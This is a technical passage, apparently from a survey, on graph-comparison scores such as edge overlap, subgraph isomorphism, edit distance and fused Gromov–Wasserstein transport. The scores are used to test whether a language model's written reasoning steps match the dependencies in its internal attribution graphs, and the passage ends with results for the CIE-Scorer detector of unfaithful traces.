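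Later methods automate the grouping using different rules. *ADAG* (2026) clusters features that have similar sources of influence and similar effects. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) merges features that share a role and a name, and names many of them after the prompt word where they are most active. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses a language model to judge, from descriptions of the features, which distinctions matter for the prompt. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the language model might merge the features for neighbouring states but keep those for Texas separate.

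Grouping nodes can remove an important arrow from the graph. If a rule puts Dallas and Texas into one supernode for "places in Texas", the arrow from Dallas to Texas disappears. The graph then seems to go straight from the question to Austin, so a trace that correctly mentions the intermediate step looks unfaithful.

The same pruning threshold can leave very different numbers of features to group. At 0.7, the graphs in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* had about 585 features, compared with 27 nodes for Ameisen and colleagues' acronym prompt. The prompts and models differ, so a reader cannot tell from the threshold alone how sparse a graph is.

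Grouping features by position is more useful for a comparison with a text graph than grouping them by meaning. Every feature in an attribution graph belongs to a token, and every token in the trace belongs to a step, so a researcher can combine all the influence between the tokens of two steps into one arrow. *Thought Anchors* does something similar with attention, averaging it over all pairs of tokens in two sentences. Adding up the influence is just as reasonable but can give a different graph. Suppose that in step 2 of the pen problem, the token "24" has an influence of 0.8 on the answer in step 4 and the other nine tokens have none, while each of the five tokens in step 3, "The discount is £5", has an influence of 0.1. The totals are 0.8 for step 2 and 0.5 for step 3, but the averages are 0.08 and 0.1. If the researcher keeps only the stronger arrow, adding gives 2→4 and averaging gives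 3→4.

Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, set negative influences to zero and rescale the arrows into each node so that they sum to 1. This keeps the numbers stable when influence passes along a chain, but setting negative influences to zero hides every case in which one step made another less likely. Rescaling also gives a filler step such as "Okay, let's see" the same total incoming weight as a calculation. If a researcher then drops all arrows below 0.15, a step that draws equally on ten earlier steps loses all its incoming arrows, because each has a weight of 0.1, while a step that draws very weakly on a single earlier step keeps its arrow, which has a weight of 1.

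### How much the graph depends on the researcher's choices

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) measured how much a graph changes with defensible choices about how to produce it. The model was GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, and its task was to complete sentences such as "When Anna and Tom went out, Tom gave the keys to" with the right name. A circuit here is a subset of the 32,491 connections between the model's attention heads and MLPs. Mahale varied seven choices: the circuit search method, how to disable a connection, the signal to put in its place, the measure of success, the rule for circuit size, the wording of the prompts and the random sample of prompts. Every option came from a published implementation. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. In the rest, no circuit met the size rule.

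Half of all pairs of circuits shared at most 4% of their combined edges. The average overlap was 14%, about 45 times what chance would give for circuits of the median size. Mahale also turned each circuit into a short statement about which layers performed the computation and how widely it was spread. The statements differed for 73% of pairs. The most common statement placed the behaviour in the early layers, and the next most common placed it in the late layers.

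Much of this disagreement comes from differences in circuit size. The circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges, and even if a 10-edge circuit lies entirely inside a 10,000-edge one, the two share only 0.1% of their combined edges. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, and asked only whether the early, middle or late layers did the computation, the answers still differed for 27% of pairs. They differed for 38% of pairs of random circuits, so the real circuits contain a modest amount of information about the model.

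The circuits might also be different versions of one mechanism. Mahale tested this by checking whether they got the same examples right, and found almost no agreement beyond chance.

Standardising one choice would not solve the problem. Fixing the measure of success helped most, but statements still differed for 59% of pairs. The sample of prompts made the least difference, about a tenth of a percentage point. That small effect matters for studies that treat a circuit as a statistical estimate, such as *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, a variance analysis by Méloux, Portet and Peyrard that Mahale cites. If a researcher varies only the random sample, the results may look stable even though another reasonable method would give a different circuit.

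Mahale's percentages come from one small model and one task, and they don't carry over directly to attribution graphs, which have features as nodes and explain a single prompt. But a researcher drawing an attribution graph of a trace also makes many choices, including the transcoder, the pruning threshold and the pooling rule, and each can change the arrows.

### What to settle before comparing the graphs

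With this much freedom, a researcher can often find a computation graph that fits the text graph. Suppose the pooled influences in the pen problem are 0.6 for 1→2, 0.5 for 2→4, 0.3 for 3→4 and 0.25 for 1→4. A threshold of 0.28 reproduces the text graph. Lowering it to 0.2 adds an arrow from the pen count to the answer, and raising it to 0.4 removes the arrow from the discount to the answer. If the researcher tries all three thresholds and reports the best score, the perfect match shows only that one of them fits.

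The researcher should therefore settle the method before calculating any score. This means choosing the step boundaries, which both graphs must share, and deciding whether the question is a node, whether arrows stand for direct or total influence, and how to treat negative influence. It also means choosing the transcoder, pooling rule and threshold. Where several options are defensible, Mahale's protocol is a good model. The researcher lists the options, runs all of them, and reports how many runs failed and what share of the rest support the main conclusion. For a structural score, the researcher should report its range across the options, the number of nodes and arrows in each graph, and the share of influence that comes from error nodes.

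Neither the text graph nor the computation graph should use data from the other. If a language model groups features after reading the trace, it can make one group per sentence, and the groups will match the sentences because it copied them. Naming features after words in the text is a milder form of the same problem. It is also easy to mistake a text graph for a computation graph. The prompt that *Thought Anchors* uses to list dependencies is meant for "causal analysis", but the language model that answers it gets only the text, so it produces a text graph. Comparing that with another text graph would measure how well two readers of the text agree.

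Information can also leak in the other direction if an annotator who knows where the model got the £5 uses that knowledge to decide whether to draw the arrow from step 3.

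## Scores that count shared edges, and the subgraph-isomorphism test

The simplest way to compare two finished graphs is to count the arrows they share. An arrow is shared if it joins the same two nodes in both graphs, so the count depends on which nodes the researcher treats as the same. In the pen problem, the text graph and graph B share one arrow if the researcher matches each step to itself, but all three if the researcher may match the steps in any way.

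### Known and searched matchings

If the nodes of both graphs are the sentences of the trace, the researcher knows which nodes match before calculating any score. The same can be true of a graph built from internal features. Shen and colleagues derive a circuit for each sentence and summarise it as one node, so node 3 of the computation graph corresponds to sentence 3 of the trace.

An ordinary attribution graph comes with no such pairing. Zhao and colleagues allowed up to 4,096 feature nodes in the graph of a single reasoning step, and the number of possible matchings grows quickly with graph size. Saraph and Milenković (2013) note in *MAGNA*, a method for aligning protein networks, that two graphs with *n* nodes each have *n*! one-to-one matchings. That is only 24 for the four steps of the pen problem, but a ten-step text graph can be matched to nodes in the 55-node acronym graph of Ameisen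 and colleagues in about 10^17 ways. Alignment programs therefore use heuristics, which look for a good matching without checking every one (Milano, Zucco and colleagues, 2022, *An Extensive Assessment of Network Embedding in PPI Network Alignment*).

Many of these programs rate the similarity of every pair of nodes and choose pairs with high ratings. MAGNA instead searches directly for matchings with many shared edges. It starts with up to 15,000 matchings, combines good ones to make new ones, and repeats this for up to 2,000 rounds. If a researcher used such a search on a trace and reported the number of shared arrows, that number would be the best score the program could find, and by itself it would support only the shape claim.

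Some pairs are already known in an attribution graph, because its output node corresponds to the answer and its token nodes to words in the prompt. *PROPER* (Kazemi, Hassani and colleagues, 2016) starts from similar known pairs, called seeds, which are pairs of proteins with very similar sequences. The program then repeatedly adds the pair of nodes with the most neighbours already matched to each other. Seeds at both ends of a reasoning graph would narrow the search but might not determine how the nodes in between match. If the pen count and the discount each had arrows only from the question and to the answer, the program could swap them without changing the score. Pooling features by the sentence they belong to avoids the search.

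### Counting shared arrows

Suppose the matching is known. Let *t* be the number of arrows in the text graph, *c* the number in the computation graph, and *s* the number they share. If we treat the text graph as a description of the computation, then

precision = *s* / *t*

recall = *s* / *c*

F1 = 2*s* / (*t* + *c*)

Precision is the share of the text's arrows that the computation also has, and recall is the share of the computation's arrows that the text also has. Switching the roles of the two graphs would swap precision and recall but leave F1 the same.

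Biologists use three similar measures. Saraph and Milenković define them for a smaller network matched into a larger one. Here the text graph takes the place of the smaller network, and *c*′ is the number of arrows between those nodes of the computation graph that have a partner in the text:

edge correctness (EC) = *s* / *t*

induced conserved structure (ICS) = *s* / *c*′

symmetric substructure score (S3) = *s* / (*t* + *c*′ − *s*)

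The denominator of S3 is the number of distinct edges when one graph is laid over the other. Saraph and Milenković illustrate the measures with two networks that have five edges each and share four. EC and ICS are both 4/5, or 0.8, and S3 is 4/6, or 0.67.

The table gives the scores for the graphs of the pen problem, with each step matched to itself. Graph D is new and has only the arrows 1→2 and 2→4, which a researcher might find if the model took the £5 discount directly from the question.

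| Graph | Shared arrows | EC | ICS | F1 | S3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (identical) | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B (same shape, other steps) | 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| C (every forward arrow) | 3 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| D (idle discount step) | 2 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.67 |

EC gives C the same perfect score as A, because it does not penalise extra arrows in the computation. Crawford, Sun and Milenković (2015), in *Fair evaluation of global network aligners*, describe the same problem when a ring of nodes is matched to a network in which every node is joined to every other. With ten nodes, the ring has 10 edges and the other network has 45. EC would still be perfect, but ICS would be only 10/45, or 0.22. However, ICS gives D a perfect score, even though the text presents a dependency that D lacks. S3 penalises both kinds of mismatch, which is why biologists came to prefer it.

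When the two graphs have the same nodes, EC is precision and ICS is recall. S3 equals F1 / (2 − F1), so S3 and F1 always rank graphs in the same order, but S3 is lower unless both are 0 or 1. Anyone comparing one paper's S3 with another's F1 has to allow for this difference. For example, Lee and colleagues' best automatic annotator had an F1 of 0.65 for arrows, which would be an S3 of 0.48.

Neither combined score shows whether the text leaves out dependencies or presents extra ones. C has an F1 of 0.67 because the computation has three dependencies that the text leaves out. A computation with half of the text's arrows and no others would also have an F1 of 0.67, but in that case the text would present dependencies that the model did not have. A researcher should therefore report EC and ICS as well as S3.

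Extra arrows also need careful interpretation if they stand for total influence, because the computation graph of a faithful trace should then include the indirect arrow 1→4. For a fair comparison, the text graph should include its indirect arrows too. Adding 1→4 to it raises the S3 of graph C from 0.5 to 0.67.

### Unmatched nodes and scattered matches

All three biological measures ignore arrows to and from nodes of the computation graph that have no partner in the text. Suppose a researcher adds the question to graph A as a fifth node, with an arrow to each step, but leaves it out of the text graph. S3 is still 1, because the arrows among the four steps haven't changed. It would be 1 even if the arrow from the question to step 4 were the strongest, as it might be if the model had worked out £19 while reading the question. Recall over the whole computation graph is 3/7, because the text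 graph has three of graph A's seven arrows. This is a good reason to include the question in both graphs.

Steps in the text can also lack a partner. Kazemi and colleagues count every edge of the smaller network in the denominator of EC, including edges whose nodes the program left unmatched. Leaving an awkward step unmatched therefore can't improve EC, but it can improve ICS, because arrows to and from the node it would have been matched to no longer count in *c*′.

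The scores also ignore where in the graph the shared arrows are. For example, a ten-step trace in which each step supports the next has nine arrows. One computation graph might have only the last five, which form an unbroken chain to the answer. Another might have every other arrow, which gives five separate pairs of steps. EC is 5/9 for both, but only the first graph contains a chain of reasoning longer than one arrow.

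Crawford and colleagues use a measure that distinguishes such cases. They find the largest connected part that the two networks share and calculate √(*N* × *E*), where *N* is the fraction of the smaller network's nodes that are in that part, and *E* is the fraction of possible edge matches there that occur. The chain contains six of the ten steps and scores 0.77, while the separate pairs score 0.45. A chain of the same length at the start of the trace would also score 0.77, so a researcher who wants to know how the model reached its answer should check whether the shared part includes the answer.

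### Two published comparisons

Lee and colleagues used precision and recall to compare their text graphs with the influence between the same steps, which they measured by suppressing attention. They varied the threshold for drawing an arrow and plotted precision against recall, so the result does not depend on a single threshold. On QwQ-32B's traces for competition mathematics, the influence scores predicted the text's arrows better than random guessing, but not significantly better than a rule that draws an arrow to each step from the nearest few steps. Most of the agreement seems to arise because nearby steps tend to be connected in both graphs.

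*LLMs Think with DAGs* also reports an F1 score for arrows, but compares different graphs. The researchers trained probes on a model's internal states to predict how deep each statement is in a proof and which statements are directly connected. They built a graph from these predictions and compared it with the graph of the known proof. Neither graph represents the model's written reasoning, so a high F1 is evidence that the internal states reflect the structure of a correct solution, not that a trace is faithful. Consistent with this, F1 rose as Qwen3-14B wrote traces that ended in correct answers, but stayed fairly flat when the answer was wrong.

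Their method of drawing the graph also gives every statement except the final one at least one outgoing arrow. In the pen problem, it could never produce graph D, in which "The discount is £5" has no outgoing arrow.

### Subgraph isomorphism

A researcher can also test whether the whole text graph occurs inside the computation graph, which is the subgraph-isomorphism problem. Both versions of the problem require a matching *f* that assigns each node of the text graph to a different node of the computation graph. In the non-induced version, every arrow *u*→*v* in the text graph must have a corresponding arrow *f*(*u*)→*f*(*v*) in the computation graph. The induced version, as *Graph pattern detection* (2019) defines it, also requires the converse, so the computation graph can't have extra arrows between the matched nodes.

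Graph A passes both versions, and D fails both because it has too few arrows. C passes the non-induced version but fails the induced one. B fails both if each step has to match itself, and passes both if the steps may match freely.

Most programs look for a matching by backtracking. *Deep Analysis on Subgraph Isomorphism* (2020) describes the general procedure: the program starts with an empty matching, adds one pair of nodes at a time, and backs up when a partial matching can't lead to a solution. Here is how a program might find the text graph in B, whose arrows are 2→3, 3→4 and 1→4:

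1. Step 4 of the text has two incoming arrows. Only node 4 of B has two, so the program matches them.
2. Step 2 of the text has an arrow to step 4, so its partner must be node 1 or node 3 of B. The program tries node 1.
3. Step 1 of the text has an arrow to step 2, but node 1 of B has no incoming arrow. The program backs up and tries node 3 for step 2.
4. Node 3 has an incoming arrow from node 2, so step 1 matches node 2. Step 3 then takes node 1, which has an arrow to node 4, and the matching is complete.

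Labels make the search much smaller. The simple version in *Fast Subgraph Matching by Exploiting Search Failures* (2020) pairs only nodes with the same label. If every step has its own label, each has just one possible partner, so no search is needed. For two graphs with the same steps, the non-induced test then passes exactly when EC is 1, and the induced test exactly when S3 is 1.

Without such labels, the problem is NP-complete, meaning a proposed matching is easy to check but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case. The size of the pattern matters most. *Graph pattern detection* notes that trying every possibility takes on the order of *n*^*k* steps for a pattern of *k* nodes in a graph of *n* nodes. QwQ-32B's text graphs on competition mathematics average 456 nodes. In a graph of that size, a three-node pattern takes about 95 million steps, which is easy for a computer,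 but a ten-node pattern takes over 10^26. Good programs avoid most of this work, and *Position Spaces and Graphs* (2026) reports that they can solve many real cases, though some kinds of graph remain hard.

### Too strict and too lax

Even with unlimited computing power, subgraph isomorphism would be a poor test of a whole trace. A trace fails if a single arrow is missing, as in graph D, even if that arrow comes from a step that only repeats the question. Long traces have almost no chance of passing. If each arrow of the text graph independently had a 95% chance of appearing in the computation graph, a graph with 20 arrows would pass 36% of the time, and one with 600 arrows would practically never pass. Annotation errors alone could make a faithful trace fail. Saraph and Milenković reject the test for protein networks for a similar reason, because biological variation makes it rare for one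 network to be an exact part of another.

The test is also too easy to pass. Graph C passes the non-induced version whatever the model writes. The induced version excludes C, but it also rejects a graph that has all the text's arrows plus the single indirect arrow 1→4. Neither version excludes B if the steps may match freely. Large attribution graphs have both problems, because a ten-node text graph might fit in an enormous number of places among thousands of densely connected features.

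The test is more useful for finding a small pattern with specific labels. In a 2025 preview of their annotation scheme, Lee and colleagues express verification, backtracking and proof by contradiction as patterns in the text graph. In the full version, an "attack" arrow from an assumption to a later reasoning step marks a proof by contradiction, because the later step refutes the assumption. A "proceed" arrow from one assumption to another usually marks a search through separate cases. They found 161 instances of proof by contradiction and 2,514 of case search, which together covered 42% of the assumptions in their data. Each pattern has only two nodes and one arrow, so finding it takes very little computation.

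A researcher could use the same approach on a computation graph. If a trace goes from Dallas to Texas to Austin, the pattern is an arrow from a Dallas node to a Texas node and another from the Texas node to an Austin node. Few nodes in the graph should have the label "Texas", so finding this pattern is much better evidence than finding three unlabelled nodes in a row. However, the labels have to come from how the features behave on other prompts, not from the trace.

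### Maximum common subgraph

Maximum common subgraph relaxes the test by measuring how much of one graph fits inside the other. The version that counts edges finds the matching under which the two graphs share the most arrows. The text graph and D share at most two of the text's three arrows, so D scores two thirds instead of failing. But if any step may be matched to any other, B again shares all three. Finding the best matching is NP-hard, so it is at least as hard as subgraph isomorphism.

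One way to discourage meaningless matches is to weight the shared edges. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Discovering large conserved functional components in global network alignment by graph matching*, multiply each shared edge by the similarity of the nodes matched at its two ends, which for proteins comes from their sequences. If the method ignores the sequences, the task becomes finding the maximum common subgraph.

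Suppose each sentence in the pen problem has a similarity of 1 to itself and 0.2 to any other. Graph A then scores 3, one point for each arrow. The free matching that made B look identical to the text scores only 0.44, because it pairs most steps with different sentences. The best matching for B scores 1.2. It keeps steps 3 and 4 in place, which makes their shared arrow worth 1, and swaps steps 1 and 2 to gain another arrow worth 0.2. The weights make B's score much lower, but the search still pairs "12 pens" with "£24" because that adds 0.2 to the total.

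### Graph edit distance

Graph edit distance is the smallest total weight of changes that turn one graph into another. The changes are usually adding, deleting or replacing a node or an arrow. The distance is *t* + *c* − 2*s* if both graphs have the same steps, the matching is fixed, and each added or deleted arrow has a weight of 1.

To turn the text graph into B, we delete 1→2 and 2→4 and add 2→3 and 1→4, so the distance is 4. The distance to C is 3, because we add three arrows, and the distance to D is 1, because we delete one. With a free matching, the distance to B would be 0.

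A computation graph with no arrows is also at a distance of 3, so by this measure a model whose steps did not influence one another fits the text as well as C and better than B. If deleting one of the text's arrows instead counts as 2 and adding one counts as 1, the distance is 3 for C and 6 for both B and the empty graph. These weights suit a researcher who thinks a dependency the text wrongly presents is worse than one it leaves out. Other weights would be just as easy to defend, so the researcher should choose a set before seeing the scores.

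The distance also grows with the size of the graphs. A distance of 4 is large for a graph with three arrows but negligible for one with 600, so scores for traces of different lengths need a common scale.

### Comparing explanations with one another

Researchers have used edit distance on reasoning graphs mainly to measure how much several explanations from the same model disagree. Da and colleagues have a model explain its answer several times and turn each explanation into a graph of sub-questions and answers. They convert the text in the graphs into lists of numbers that represent its meaning, so the edit distance reflects both wording and structure. They treat large differences as a sign of uncertainty.

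*GRAPHEVAL* (Revalor, Quer and colleagues, 2026) uses a faster method than exact edit distance, which would take too long to calculate for every pair of graphs. The model writes several chains of thought for a question and marks which earlier steps each step depends on. A second model splits the steps into simple facts while keeping those dependencies. The method then pairs the facts in two graphs to minimise the total difference in meaning, and separately pairs the dependencies. It adds a fixed penalty for anything left unpaired, scales the result by the size of the graphs, and combines it with the similarity of the conclusions.

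In their example, a laptop has 2% battery left, its charger is available, and the user needs to keep working. In two of five chains, the recommendation is to plug in the charger, and the distance between their graphs is 0.10 on a scale from 0 to about 1. In the other three, the recommendation is to lower the screen brightness, and distances involving their graphs average 0.50.

Pairing facts and dependencies separately is faster, but it ignores whether matched dependencies join matched facts, which matters most for a structural comparison. All dependencies are weighted equally, so their part of the distance depends only on how many each graph has. In the pen problem, A and B have the same sentences and three arrows each, so the method would put them at the same distance from the text graph. Revalor and colleagues chose this design to avoid penalising chains that express the same reasoning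 in different ways. It makes sense for that purpose, but it would not work as a test of the dependency claim.

They report that in 88.9% of the configurations they tested, uncertainty rose as the reasoning became less faithful. But in their laptop example, they call a chain "unfaithful" if it invents a fact, such as that charging at 2% damages the battery, or leaves a gap in the logic. A reader can find these faults in the argument without looking inside the model.

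Both methods compare graphs built from text that a model wrote, including its own account of which steps depend on which, so neither compares an explanation with the model's computation. Agreement between the graphs shows that the model explains itself consistently, but a consistent explanation can still be unfaithful.

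## Optimal-transport scores

The scores described so far either use a fixed matching between steps or search for the best one-to-one matching. Optimal transport allows a soft matching, which can divide one node among several partners. This helps when the graphs have different numbers of nodes, as a text graph and an attribution graph usually do. Shen and colleagues based their detector of unfaithful traces on an optimal-transport distance.

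### From moving mass to comparing graphs

Optimal transport comes from logistics. Suppose a company has half its stock at kilometre 0 of a road and half at kilometre 1, and its shops need half at kilometre 0 and half at kilometre 3. The cheapest plan leaves the first half where it is and moves the second half 2 km. The cost is the share of stock moved times the distance, 0.5 × 2 = 1. This lowest cost is the Wasserstein distance between the stock and the demand.

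To compare traces this way, a researcher gives each step a mass, also called its node weight, and uses the difference in meaning between two steps as the distance mass travels between them. In the pen problem, each of the four steps has a mass of 1/4. The Wasserstein distance ignores the arrows, and the text graph and graphs A to D all contain the same four sentences, so no mass has to move and the distance is 0 every time.

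The Gromov–Wasserstein distance uses the arrows and ignores the sentences. Let *T*(*i*,*j*) be 1 if the text graph has an arrow from step *i* to step *j*, and 0 if not. Let *M*(*k*,*l*) be the same for nodes *k* and *l* of the computation graph, and let π(*i*,*k*) be the mass that the matching sends from step *i* to node *k*. The cost of a matching is

the sum of (*T*(*i*,*j*) − *M*(*k*,*l*))² × π(*i*,*k*) × π(*j*,*l*)

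over all pairs of steps and all pairs of nodes. A term adds to the cost when two steps have an arrow between them but the nodes matched to them do not, or the reverse. The distance is the lowest cost of any matching that uses up all the mass in both graphs. Some definitions also take a root or divide by two, which doesn't change how graphs rank.

If each step has to match itself, every arrow that appears in only one graph adds 1/4 × 1/4, or 1/16, to the cost. The text graph and B differ in four arrows, so the cost is 0.25.

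| Graph | Each step matched to itself | Free matching |
|---|---|---|
| A (identical) | 0 | 0 |
| B (same shape, other steps) | 0.25 | 0 |
| C (every forward arrow) | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| D (idle discount step) | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |

The ranking of B and C depends on whether the steps may move. With the steps held in place, C is closer to the text than B is. With a free matching, B matches the text perfectly, but C still scores 0.1875 because it has three more arrows than the text graph and no matching can remove them.

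With the matching fixed, the transport distances are the edit distances of 4, 3 and 1 divided by 16, the square of the number of steps. So when the matching is known and the arrows have no weights, the transport formula gives no more information than a count of shared arrows. Dividing by the square also makes long traces look good. Two graphs with 456 nodes and 750 arrows each would have a distance of only 0.007 even if they shared no arrows, so the division does not solve edit distance's problem with traces of different lengths.

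### Combining meaning and structure

*Fused Gromov-Wasserstein distance for structured objects* (Vayer, Chapel and colleagues, 2018) describes two four-node graphs that have the same shape and the same four labels, but no matching between them preserves both. Graph B has the same relation to the text graph. Its Wasserstein distance from the text graph is 0 because the sentences are the same, and its Gromov–Wasserstein distance is 0 because the shape is the same, but each distance is 0 under a different matching.

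The fused Gromov–Wasserstein (FGW) distance requires one matching to do both jobs. Vayer, Chapel and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Transport for structured data with application on graphs*, define its cost as

(1 − α) × (the cost of moving mass between steps that differ in meaning) + α × (the Gromov–Wasserstein cost)

where α is between 0 and 1. Setting α to 0 gives the Wasserstein distance, and setting it to 1 gives the Gromov–Wasserstein distance. In between, the distance is 0 only if some one-to-one matching preserves the masses, the meanings and the structure.

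Suppose that matching a sentence in the pen problem to itself carries no penalty, and matching it to any other sentence carries a penalty of 0.8 per unit of mass. At α = 0.5, the matching with the lowest total penalty for B leaves every step in place, and the distance is half of 0.25, or 0.125. At α = 0.9, the lowest-penalty matching moves three of the steps so that the shape matches exactly. Three quarters of the mass then moves at a penalty of 0.8 per unit, and the distance is 0.1 × 0.75 × 0.8, or 0.06.

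| α | B | C | Closer to the text graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.094 | C |
| 0.9 | 0.060 | 0.169 | B |

α also determines how strongly the sentences' meanings constrain the matching. Its effect depends on the units used to measure meaning and structure, so the same α can have a strong effect in one study and a weak one in another. Pan, Haasler and Frossard (2024), in *Subgraph Matching via Partial Optimal Transport*, rescale the meaning and structure terms before weighting them equally, which makes α easier to interpret.

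### Node weights and the direction of arrows

Most researchers give every node the same mass, but Vayer and colleagues point out that unequal masses can express importance. Unequal masses can also account for differences in step size. Suppose an annotator merges steps 1 and 2 of the text into one node, while the computation graph A still has four nodes. If the merged node has a mass of 1/2, it can take all the mass of both steps. The cost is then 0.125, because the merged node can't represent the arrow 1→2 and its arrow to the answer implies a link from step 1 to step 4 that A lacks. If the three text nodes have a mass of 1/3 each, the merged node can't take all the mass of steps 1 and 2, so some of it has to go to the wrong node.

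The 2019 definition assumes undirected graphs. Without directions, the text graph (1–2–4–3) and the plain chain 1→2→3→4 are both lines of four nodes, so their Gromov–Wasserstein distance would be 0. But two separate arrows meet at the answer in the text graph, while only one reaches it in the chain. When directions are kept, even the best one-to-one matching leaves two mismatched arrows.

The formula can handle directed graphs because *T*(*i*,*j*) and *T*(*j*,*i*) may differ. *The Gromov-Wasserstein distance between networks and stable network invariants* (2018) develops the theory for asymmetric networks. *Optimal transport distances for directed, weighted graphs* (2023) instead converts a directed graph into symmetric distances between its nodes and then compares those distances. Many applications use shortest-path length as the distance between nodes, but in a reasoning graph some of these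 distances would be infinite, a problem that a table of arrows avoids. For example, no directed path leads from step 4 back to step 1, or from step 1 to step 3.

### Finding the cheapest matching

Researchers had long asserted that the Gromov–Wasserstein distance is NP-hard to compute. *Graph Distortion Distances, Gromov–Hausdorff and the Hardness of Gromov–Wasserstein* (Breitung, Gervens and Pörzgen, 2026) gave the first formal proof, which holds even for simple graphs of the same size with equal masses. *A Note on the NP-Hardness on Quadratic Optimization over Doubly Stochastic Matrices* (Soh, 2026) gave a more elementary proof for the squared version. Soh's proof compares a ring of nodes with an arbitrary graph. The minimum value of the objective shows whether the graph contains a loop that visits every node exactly once, which is a well-known hard problem.

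Programs therefore usually look for a good matching without guaranteeing the best one. Vayer and colleagues use a method called conditional gradient:

1. Spread the mass of each step over all the nodes of the other graph, in proportion to their masses.
2. Calculate how the total cost would change if a little more mass went from each step to each node.
3. Treat those changes as moving costs and solve an ordinary transport problem, which is easy.
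4. Move the current matching towards that solution, as far as lowers the cost most, and return to step 2.

The method stops at a matching that small changes do not improve, but a very different matching may be better. In the pen problem, the starting matching has a transport cost of about 0.30 even when the two graphs are identical. A faithful trace therefore looks unfaithful if the search stops at a poor matching.

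According to *Globally solving the Gromov-Wasserstein problem for point clouds* (2023), symmetries and repeated patterns are particularly likely to mislead such methods. Reasoning traces often repeat patterns. If the steps for pricing pens, pencils and rubbers are the same, a solver could match the pens to the pencils and then be unable to correct the matching through small changes.

Slower methods can find better matchings. *Semidefinite Relaxations of the Gromov-Wasserstein Distance* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) describes one that frequently found the best matching, along with a proof that it was optimal. But *Gromov-Wasserstein at Scale, Beyond Squared Norms* (2026) reports that global methods can handle at most a few hundred points, which is enough for a short trace but not for a typical QwQ-32B trace on competition mathematics. For long traces, a researcher can at least run the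 solver from several starting points, including the natural order of the sentences, and keep the matching with the lowest objective value.

### Leaving nodes unmatched

The standard distances must match all the mass, even if a node has no real partner. For example, the earlier version of graph A has the question as a fifth node, which the text graph lacks. Each text step has a mass of 1/4 and each computation node only 1/5, so a fifth of every step's mass must go to the question. If the rest stays in place, the cost is about 0.17, nearly as much as for graph C, even though graph A and the text graph have identical arrows among the four steps.

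Partial versions allow some mass to stay unmatched. *Fused Partial Gromov-Wasserstein for Structured Objects* (Bai, Tran and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to do this. One sets the amount of mass to match, and the other penalizes each unmatched part. The researchers tested the first by adding irrelevant nodes to half of the graphs in several datasets and using the distances to classify the graphs. On one synthetic dataset, adding 30% more nodes cut the accuracy of ordinary FGW from 97.7% to 49.3%, while the accuracy of the partial version fell only to 94.3%. However, the researchers gave the partial version the number of genuine nodes in each graph, and nobody knows how many nodes in an attribution graph should have a match in the text.

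Pan and colleagues use a partial distance to find a small graph inside a large one. They add a dummy node to the small graph, and any node of the large graph can send its mass there without adding to the distance. This works like a subgraph-isomorphism test that tolerates a few wrong arrows in the best match. When they searched for five-node patterns in random graphs, the success rate fell quickly as the large graph grew, probably because the solver got stuck more often. Comparing the pattern with the neighbourhood of one node at a time kept the success rate very high.

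In the example with the question node, a partial distance that matches only the four steps is 0 because it ignores the arrows from the question, as S3 does. A low partial distance therefore means little unless the researcher also reports which nodes the matching left out and how much they influenced the answer.

### When the matching should be free

Attribution graphs usually require a free matching, which is also useful when one graph has coarser steps than the other. If both graphs have the same sentences as nodes, a free matching ignores the known correspondence between them, so a low distance supports only the shape claim.

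*Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models* (2026) uses both approaches to compare models that answered the same prompts. One measure compares the models' answers prompt by prompt. Another, a Gromov–Wasserstein distance, ignores the prompts and compares only how the answers within each model differ from one another. Two models could be close by the second measure while giving quite different answers to every prompt.

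Reporting both costs is just as useful for traces. In the pen problem, the cost for B falls from 0.25 to 0 when the matching is no longer fixed, so the mismatch is entirely in which steps the arrows join. The cost for C doesn't change, so its mismatch is in the number of arrows.

### CIE-Scorer

Shen and colleagues built a detector, CIE-Scorer, that computes an FGW distance between two graphs of the same sentences and classifies the trace as unfaithful if the distance exceeds a threshold. They tested it on traces from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

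CIE-Scorer first builds a small attribution graph, or circuit, for each sentence. Tracing every token would take too much memory, so it selects the tokens that seem to matter. It drops the tokens that the model was most certain about when it wrote them. It then replaces each remaining token with an alternative, has the model rewrite the rest of the sentence, and measures how much the sentence's meaning and the model's predictions for what comes next change. Tokens rank higher when these changes are larger and when the model was less certain about the original token. CIE-Scorer keeps the top few tokens that don't duplicate one another, then traces how features at these tokens influence the last of them.

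A graph neural network, which repeatedly combines each node's data with its neighbours' data, then turns each circuit into a list of numbers. These lists are the nodes of the "internal" graph. For the "external" graph, CIE-Scorer averages the model's layer-15 internal states over the tokens of each sentence. A small network called the adaptor converts these averages into the same format as the circuit lists.

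Both graphs get their arrows from one rule. For a sentence *i* and a later sentence *j*,

weight(*i*→*j*) = (1 if *j* comes directly after *i*, otherwise 0) + λ × similarity(*i*,*j*)

where the similarity compares the two lists of numbers and counts as 0 if it is negative, and λ sets its importance. The rule then rescales the arrows out of each sentence to add up to 1. All sentences have the same mass, and α is 0.5, or 0.4 for one of the datasets.

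The graph neural network and the adaptor learn from traces that annotators have labelled faithful or unfaithful. If *s* is the distance for a trace, the training loss is

*s* for a faithful trace

max(0, *m* − *s*) for an unfaithful trace

where *m* is a margin. Training therefore pulls the two graphs of a faithful trace together, and pushes those of an unfaithful trace apart until their distance reaches *m*.

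### How well it detects unfaithful traces

The four datasets come from FaithCoT-Bench, whose labels reflect human judgement. The table shows results in percent, alongside the best result from any rival method on each measure.

| Dataset | Accuracy | Best rival | F1 | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LogicQA (logic) | 69.0 | 57.5 | 60.8 | 59.4 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 78.0 | 68.0 | 71.5 | 67.3 |
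| AQuA (algebra word problems) | 77.0 | 73.7 | 72.8 | 70.3 |
| HLE-Bio (biomedicine) | 78.0 | 70.2 | 79.7 | 76.2 |

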